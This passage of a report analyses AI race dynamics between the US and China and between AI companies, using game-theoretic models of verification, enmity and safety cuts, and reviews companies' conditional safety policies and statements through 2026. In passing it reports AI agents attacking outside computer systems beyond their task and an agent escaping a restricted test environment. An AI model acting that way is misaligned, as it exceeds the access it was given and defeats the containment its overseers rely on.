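The example also treats any loss of the lead during the pause as decisive. Yet in the same model, the original leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because its research is much faster. If only that final step mattered, the trailing state would gain little by cheating. On the other hand, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. The danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman emphasize, would be a further drawback.

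### How mixed signals could raise the price

None of these studies measures how leaders' words affect verification. The effects described here are inferences from the models.

If a country boasts about winning the AI race, its rival could suspect that it is more tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. If the leader believed that the trailing state valued control at 5, the last possible date for an agreement would move from month 18.9 to about month 11 under the same formulas. If it believed the value was 8, no monitoring that both would pay for could deter cheating, even on the first day. But a boast would do this only if it changed the leader's estimate, and governments may learn little from boasts they expect to hear anyway.

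Erratic statements could also make a government doubt that its rival responds to incentives at all. At the start of Gan's pause, the cheapest effective monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough to deter a rival who weighs the odds. A government that did not trust its rival to weigh them might want a 90 percent chance. That would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either state would pay for.

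Mixed signals could also use up the response window. In both models, every alarm is true, but real evidence would be less clear. A jump in a data centre's power use could come from weather forecasting, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. Officials who believed the rival's friendly speeches might call a finding an accident, while their colleagues cited the hostile speeches and called it cheating. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding moves the last possible date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Here a contradictory record might do more harm than a consistently hostile one, because a government that already expected cheating would have less to argue about.

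Finally, rivalrous talk could make inspections harder to accept. A map of a data centre's power supply is more dangerous in the hands of a state that seems likely to attack the centre. In Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept other countries suspicious and contributed to the war of 2003. But the United States really was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow, so the case is better evidence about the effects of hostile policy than of hostile talk.

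### Why distrust can also lead to a deal

Distrust gives negotiators a reason to insist on terms they can check. Governments that trusted each other completely would have no reason to pay for inspectors. In 1972, when relations were friendlier, American and Soviet leaders accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it.

Such terms also make each side's sincerity less important. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections exposed no secrets, a deal would always be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the other side would see any cheating and respond. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options at the end of the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty possible. Arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence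 and foreign policy website.

Engineers can also design hardware for governments that distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a secure processor that would monitor each AI chip and prove how its owner had used it. Because a government might fear that its rival had hidden a way to control or deceive the device, each bloc could build its own version of the processor, and the device would lock if the two versions disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart finished devices chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors who checked one in every thousand would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them.

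Rivalry may even lead governments to fund some of the verification tools. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed to enforce American chip controls could serve as a trial run for an international agreement. But Beijing might not want to rely on tools that Washington designed to restrict it. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets a foreign government switch off their chips.

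Distrust therefore makes governments want more verification, but it also makes verification harder to provide. The hopeful argument is strongest where a check works quickly and reveals few secrets. Baker and colleagues describe research towards such checks, including trusted computers that could confirm that a developer had followed a rule without showing its model to the inspectors. If those tools worked, the safe maximum in Coe and Vaynman's model would rise, and governments could accept closer monitoring without first becoming friendlier. But they would have to build and test the tools together well before needing them, and hostile talk could delay that work.

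### What small first steps would reveal

Joining talks reveals little about a government's aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for seeking an agreement: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government that wanted to slow its rival while continuing its own work could attend the same meetings as one that wanted mutual restraint.

A government planning to race could join the US–China incident channel while giving up almost nothing, and report only what its rival already knew. An early warning about an accident that the rival could not have discovered would be more informative, because it would expose a weakness and might bring demands for restrictions. But a racing government might send that warning anyway if it needed help to contain the damage. The warning would show a willingness to share bad news, which is useful in an emergency, but not a willingness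 to slow down. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify arrangements for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, so neither side could be sure that the other was sending every alert it should.

A state also gives up little by sharing its methods for testing models. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify an exchange of knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate the danger of misuse. Both a cautious government and a racing one would benefit from better tests, so a rival could not use the exchange to tell them apart.

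Sharing test results would reveal more than sharing test methods, particularly if the results were for models that a company had not released. A government that shared them would give its rival information about its own developers' progress. The rival would learn even more if its experts could repeat the tests in a facility that both sides had checked, because it would no longer have to take the results on trust. Neither sharing the results nor repeating the tests would rule out a more capable model elsewhere.

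A trial inspection of one data centre would be a larger commitment. The two governments could agree to count the chips, compare them with the records and install cameras at the entrances. A government with a secret project elsewhere could also allow this, but it would help set a precedent that might later expose the project. Inspectors would also learn how quickly the hosts let them in and how they explained any missing chips. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government that wanted an agreement might still refuse if its armed forces used the same building.

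## How perceived hostility leads competitors to cut safety

Until governments can inspect each other's AI projects, every developer has to decide how much safety work to do while a rival may be catching up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, teams take fewer precautions when they have more enmity, defined as how much a team would lose if a rival won, even if the rival's AI were safe.

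### The race model

Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

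Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. It can also overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays if:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader would therefore lose the race if it chose a safety level above Δ/e. A lower level would only add risk, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

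If Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If e rises to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5 percent. Real governments might accept such odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

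In the spiral of fear, governments arm because they doubt each other's aims. These two teams know each other's aims and cut safety anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but only the trailing team's enmity matters in this calculation. The leader has to cut safety because the trailing team fears the leader's victory. A leading team that boasts about what it will do after winning may therefore make its own project more dangerous.

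### When the leader misjudges its rival

The leader might also be wrong about how much the trailing team dreads defeat. Suppose that Δ is 0.3, and that the leader chooses its safety level first and the trailing team then responds. The same arithmetic gives these chances of disaster:

| | Trailing team's enmity is 0.4 | Trailing team's enmity is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader believes it is 0.4 | 25%, leader wins | 55%, trailing team wins |
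| Leader believes it is 0.8 | 62.5%, leader wins | 62.5%, leader wins |

If the leader exaggerates the trailing team's hostility, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 62.5 percent, even though the trailing team would never have tried to overtake it.

A leader that is unsure whether the trailing team is hostile has to choose between the two safety levels. If its own enmity is 0.8, it does better with the lower level once it thinks the trailing team is more than 57 percent likely to be the hostile kind. A single ambiguous speech could halve the leader's precautions if its estimate is already near 57 percent, but even a very hostile speech might change nothing if the estimate is far from that.

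### Words about aims and words about strength

Signals about intentions can change enmity, while signals about capability change what each side believes about the gap, Δ. The chance of disaster depends on both:

| | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Gap of 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Gap of 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

When Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins", he gave Beijing a reason to think it would lose a great deal if America won. Bessent's remark that China was probably many years behind in chips was about the size of the gap between the two countries. The American accusation in September 2026 that Chinese companies had copied American models was hostile, and it also implied that Chinese developers had a quick way to catch up. In the model, both the hostility and the prospect of a smaller gap would lead the leader to cut safety.

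Exaggerating one's own strength can lead a rival to race faster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. Instead they sped up, and by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The paper suggests that the United States might not have raced if Khrushchev had proved his claim. However, the example offers little evidence on whether the Americans also took fewer precautions.

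### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts about capability. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
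|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only spoil a win it would have had anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes great risks whenever the other team is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, a close race is more likely than a race between two weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge.

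In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Developers now know far more about each other, since they can test any model a rival has released.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. Luck matters less as a parameter they call decisiveness, m, increases. If m is 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65 percent chance of winning. In the limit where m is infinite, the team with the higher score always wins, and the results for public capabilities match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

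Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when both decisiveness and enmity are high. In their example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at m = 6. Even then the difference may be small, since with these values and no luck, their formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49.5 percent in both cases. At lower decisiveness, public knowledge reduces risk because the leader gains less by cutting safety to stay just ahead. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

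So the case for secrecy is weaker than the original model suggested. Whether it applies to AI depends on decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small advantage wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, but suggest that states probably believe it is high when they expect rapid progress.

More competitors usually make matters worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with e at 0.5, μ at 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, these companies race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off.

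### What makes care pay, and what words can change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask how developers could escape such a race. They define cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while competing freely in other ways. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large shared gains if everyone takes care, small losses for a company that takes care alone, small gains for one that cuts corners alone, and large shared losses if everyone cuts corners.

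Suppose that two companies each get 3 if both take care and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the careful company gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round each company does better by cutting corners, however much it trusts its rival. If rules or penalties reduce the 4 to 2, taking care is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the careful company also gets 0.5 instead of 0 when its rival cuts corners, that threshold falls to about 33 percent.

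Words alone can affect some of these conditions more than others:

| Condition | What words alone could do |
|---|---|
| Trust | Raise it, if the rival has reason to believe them |
| Shared gains | Point out gains that developers have overlooked |
| Losses from taking care alone | Almost nothing |
| Gains from cutting corners alone | Correct an exaggerated belief in the value of being first |
| Shared losses | Draw attention to a danger that developers have underrated |

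Correcting mistaken beliefs about the advantage of being first may matter a good deal. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and face clearer regulations. A leader who keeps insisting that the first country to build advanced AI will win everything encourages a belief that makes it attractive to cut corners.

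Trust is hard to create by talking. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company's statement of ethical commitment cannot signal its intentions unless such statements reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Rosenstock adds that expensive signals might be incompatible with success in a competitive market.

A binding promise to share the gains would reduce enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to this idea. Return to the two teams with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.8, and suppose that whichever team wins must give 0.2 of its prize to the other. Overtaking then pays only if:

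0.8 × (s − 0.3) > 0.4 × s, or s > 0.6

The leader's safety level rises from 0.375 to 0.6, and its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.48 because the lower chance of disaster is worth more than the share it gives away. But the winner would be better off breaking the promise after winning, so a speech offering to share the benefits of AI would not have the same effect as an enforceable contract.

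### Does a lead buy safety?

Many people who want their side to stay ahead argue that a secure lead is the best protection, since a leader with no close rival can take its time. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance that a very advanced AI is safe starts near zero and grows with the time its developer spends on safety research, so a lead that provides more time could be very valuable.

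The race model supports much of this argument. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by its rival's enmity, so doubling the lead lowers the risk as much as halving the enmity. A leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity can be completely safe, no matter how hostile the rival sounds.

Efforts to widen the lead may also increase enmity. If new chip restrictions raised the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but doubled the rival's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Widening a lead makes the race safer only if the gap grows by a larger percentage than the enmity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race. Only one side can follow the advice to stay ahead, and if the trailing team catches up, Δ is 0 and the winner takes no precautions.

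A larger gap may not be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

In Gan's illustrative figures, a leader that stopped advancing its systems would have about a year before its rival caught up, and a year of safety research would lower the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. But a leader that slows down while its rival races can raise the total risk. In one of his examples, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own programme safer but lets the rival catch up late in the race, when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

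### Whether the leader would use its lead

A leader with time to work on safety may not use it that way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

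Suppose that safety knowledge advances half as fast as a firm at full speed, and that a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh measure how dangerous racing is by a rate of risk, which gives three ranges:

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or joint restraint, depending on what each expects |
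| Above 1 | Joint restraint, but not permanent racing by both |

In one example, the danger is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to keep racing after drawing level, it races, because racing is worth 0.3448 and slowing down only 0.3396. If it expects the rival to slow down too, it slows down at once. At this level of danger, the lead gives the firm room to slow down, but it does so only if the rival has been reassuring enough. When the danger is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never will, which is good evidence that a lead can improve safety without trust.

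In their model, greater rivalry can also favor safety. If a rival's progress hurt a firm's profits 50 percent more and the danger stayed the same, the firms could sustain joint restraint at a danger of 0.25 or more, instead of 0.5 or more. Each firm would gain less from a race in which both advanced, so it would give up less by holding back. Permanent racing would still be possible up to a danger of 1.

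Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in the middle range. A firm that hid six months of full-speed work would gain a lead worth three months of such work before its rival could respond. This is compatible with the finding that public knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close behind can tempt a leader to cut safety, but a firm has less reason to cheat if its rival would quickly see it speed up.

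Trust has a more direct role in a related model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which each firm suspects its rival might be a kind that never stops. The technology is so dangerous that a rational firm would stop at once if its rival did. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A leader who vows to win whatever other countries do could therefore do great damage where trust is already fragile.

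Faster detection doesn't always help. A firm that can quickly see when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can make an immediate stop by both firms impossible to sustain, and only a larger improvement makes it possible again.

### What people did in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested some of these ideas on 338 people. Pairs of participants played rival companies and chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After each round they saw each other's choices and progress. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of losing everything after winning, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

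A rival's unsafe choice was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. Among players who were level with their rival and had chosen safely in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, which fits the argument that a lead encourages caution. But the evidence for this effect was weak, and in one version of the analysis it was not statistically significant.

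The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their original predictions had failed. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. A reckless winner also harmed only itself. Most importantly for mixed signals, players were reacting to what their rivals did, and the experiment did not test whether hostile words have a similar effect.

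### What the models leave out

The models of enmity also omit what leaders say in public. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a fixed number that everyone knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues do the same in their basic model, though they later let it vary. A government's fear of defeat depends on its rival's weapons, alliances, past conduct and statements. None of these studies measures how much a hostile remark could change that fear. The models also cap enmity at 1, which excludes a leader who would rather risk disaster for everyone than see an enemy win.

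The basic race model assumes that precautions only slow a developer down, but some safety work also makes a product more useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research in which investments in safety and in progress support each other. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also compete to be first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this mainly to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which make companies pay for the harm they cause. Where these pressures are strong, a developer might keep testing carefully however hostile its rival seems.

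The basic model may be too optimistic because it counts only the winner's precautions, when a company that is behind can also release a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined what happens when the loser's precautions count too. If both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.8 and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, each side's safety level falls by 40 percent, because each bears the burden of its own precautions while its rival gets part of the benefit.

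## What AI company leaders say about competitors, and their safety commitments

On 30 November 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals to restrain AI development, but both also gave reasons to continue it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but also that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on superintelligence. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and wrote that countries had a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

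Company leaders can raise or lower a competitor's fear of losing by what they say, and they also decide how much safety work their companies do.

### Calls to slow down and reasons to stay ahead

Amodei (2026) had already argued for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought this could gain time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI".

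In November Amodei described the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He had been blunter at Davos in January 2026, when he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

This position can be coherent, since someone who would slow down with China but not alone has the preferences of an assurance game. But a Chinese official would see an invitation to slow down from people who also want to withhold chips and keep their lead, and someone who planned to take advantage of China's slowdown would issue the same invitation. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage.

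The other leaders have sent similar messages:

- **Altman** told a Senate committee in May 2025 that American models were the best in the world but that the lead over China was not large. In September 2026 he urged the UN Security Council to support shared standards for advanced AI.
- **Demis Hassabis**, who heads Google DeepMind, co-wrote Google's announcement in February 2025 that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance at the same time. In January 2026 Hassabis said that Chinese models might be only months behind, and that he would support a pause if every company and country joined it.
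- **Elon Musk** signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The same month he said that China was interested in an international framework for regulating AI. In January 2026 he predicted that China would far exceed the rest of the world in computing power for AI.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leading company has a commercial reason to welcome limits that would preserve its lead, whether or not it is sincere about the danger.

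Most of these offers of restraint depend on what others do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposed a less conditional first step. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. A pause would be much harder for an exploiter to copy than an essay, but if the talks failed, the United States would have lost part of its lead.

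### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several companies have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it opens a new one. If OpenAI confirms that another leading developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements.

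Anthropic made a broader change. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that division. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promised to try to meet them when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

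| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Confidence that rivals are following the industry-wide measures, which makes Anthropic's stricter commitments apply |
| Who decides | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides | Anthropic judges whether it is confident |
| Disclosure | A public statement that it has adjusted its safeguards, and information showing that they are still stronger than the rival's | Public safety goals and risk reports, with some redactions |
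| Limit on weakening | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards that stay above the rival's | The measures that Anthropic promised to take alone |

OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic must raise its own if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's commitment resembles an assurance game, in which each player holds back if it expects the others to, but it requires evidence about several competitors at once.

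Anthropic still promised some safeguards unconditionally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cites protections against chemical and biological weapons, including software that screens requests to the company's models. But it found that Anthropic had turned some earlier promises into recommendations for the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

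Anthropic withdrew this promise because of what it expected competitors to do, not in response to any particular action by a rival. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Statements by competitors' leaders are one source of such expectations.

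Google DeepMind was vaguer when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy also contains an argument for cooperation. For AI that could automate most AI research, it recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by each other, so an agreement would make the recommended security cheaper than it would be if the companies were hostile.

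### How one company's claim can lower the standard

A clause like OpenAI's is defensible. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 5.1 percent. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would then prevent little harm and might block useful medical research.

But if ten companies reasoned this way and each added 0.1 percentage points, the chance would reach 6 percent, even though each could truthfully report that its own contribution was small.

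Another danger is that a company will underestimate its rival's safeguards and weaken its own. For example, OpenAI might be at 80 on a 100-point scale of protection and its rival at 70. If the rival has published little, OpenAI might estimate its level at 40 and drop to 45, believing it is still the more protective of the two. If the rival has a similar clause, it could then drop to 50. Both companies would have become less careful, although neither was reckless to begin with.

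OpenAI guards against this by committing to "rigorously confirm" the facts and share information that supports its claim. A rival could then publicly dispute the claim, but might have to reveal its own safeguards to do so convincingly. The clause names no outside body to check the claim, and because it covers rivals' unreleased models, others may be unable to see the evidence. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision the day after it took effect.

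OpenAI's advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's duty to announce a change applies only under the competitor clause, so rivals' products could influence an ordinary review without a separate announcement.

Still, a boast by Musk or a speech in Beijing could not by itself trigger OpenAI's clause, because the company must confirm that a dangerous system exists. The clause is therefore less sensitive to mixed signals than a general fear of falling behind would be.

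### The proposal of 30 November and the reply

The latest exchange between the companies began in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later. They proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

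They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Better models have lower scores, so under a limit, companies could not go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough.

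On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in return for OpenAI's, and offered to collaborate. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterward. That second stage teaches skills such as coding by rewarding the model for good answers or completed tasks. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that the limit would push companies to do so. He also considered the measure easy to game.

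Rivals should give different weight to the things that the two companies offered or described that week:

| Offer or act | Kind of signal | What a careless company would lose by copying it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | Cheap talk | Nothing |
| Altman and Brockman's agreed limits | Cheap talk so far | Nothing until there is a number, a checker and a penalty |
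| Kaplan's offer to collaborate | Cheap talk | Nothing |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures | Slightly costly, paid at once | Some secrecy about its progress |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Costly, paid at once | Time, though it might need the pause for repairs |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Costly, paid with each model | Two weeks of faster research each time |
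| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | Costly, paid at once | At least six weeks of that work |

Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did report that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But it did so after an agent had escaped from a restricted test environment, so a company that cared only about its own security might have done the same.

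The loss figures are more interesting because companies rarely publish such data, and Kaplan responded to a disclosure with one of his own instead of a speech. This exchange resembles the small reciprocal steps that Osgood recommended during the Cold War. Each company also learns more from the figures about how close its rival is, which can raise or lower the risk in the race model.

Anthropic's two delays, which came with Amodei's November essay, are easier to observe than a promise to be careful, at least for evaluators inside the company. However, the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic was asking every company to accept a longer wait than it had accepted alone, which could reflect a sincere fear of losing ground, a wish to slow its rivals, or both.

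### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026, about two weeks after his "hoax" remark. Its commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

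Signing the accord was a weak signal, because a company could sign and change nothing. The dates make it slightly stronger, because anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. A company that has not will have broken a public promise to a government that controls its chip exports and buys its products.

Hiring an auditor is also a weak signal, because the fee is small for companies of this size and even a careless company could pay it. The companies are also due to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An audit would reveal much more about a company's intentions if the auditors could see unreleased models, interview staff and publish unfavourable findings without the company's permission.

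Anthropic's experience with outside evaluators illustrates the difficulty. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun working inside the company and that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, was one of the organisations with unusual access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

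Rivals cannot fully check Anthropic's claims about its pace without seeing information that might help them catch up. Arms control involves the same trade-off between transparency and security on a larger scale. Officials in Beijing would learn even less from an American audit because they would see only the published version.

### Where companies have cut corners, and where they have held back

The public record from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI companies weakened some safety practices and also took some costly precautions. The causes listed in the table are judgements, because no company has published a full account of its reasons.

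| Date | What happened | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report | Rival products, though Google called the release experimental |
| April 2025 | Reports appeared that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety testing | Rival products |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report | Its own rules: it did not class the model as a frontier model |
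| May 2025 | xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that the model needed them | Its own safety policy |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model that anyone could download, to run more safety tests | The danger that it could not recall the model |
| July–August 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before its safety report | Rival products or weak internal procedures |
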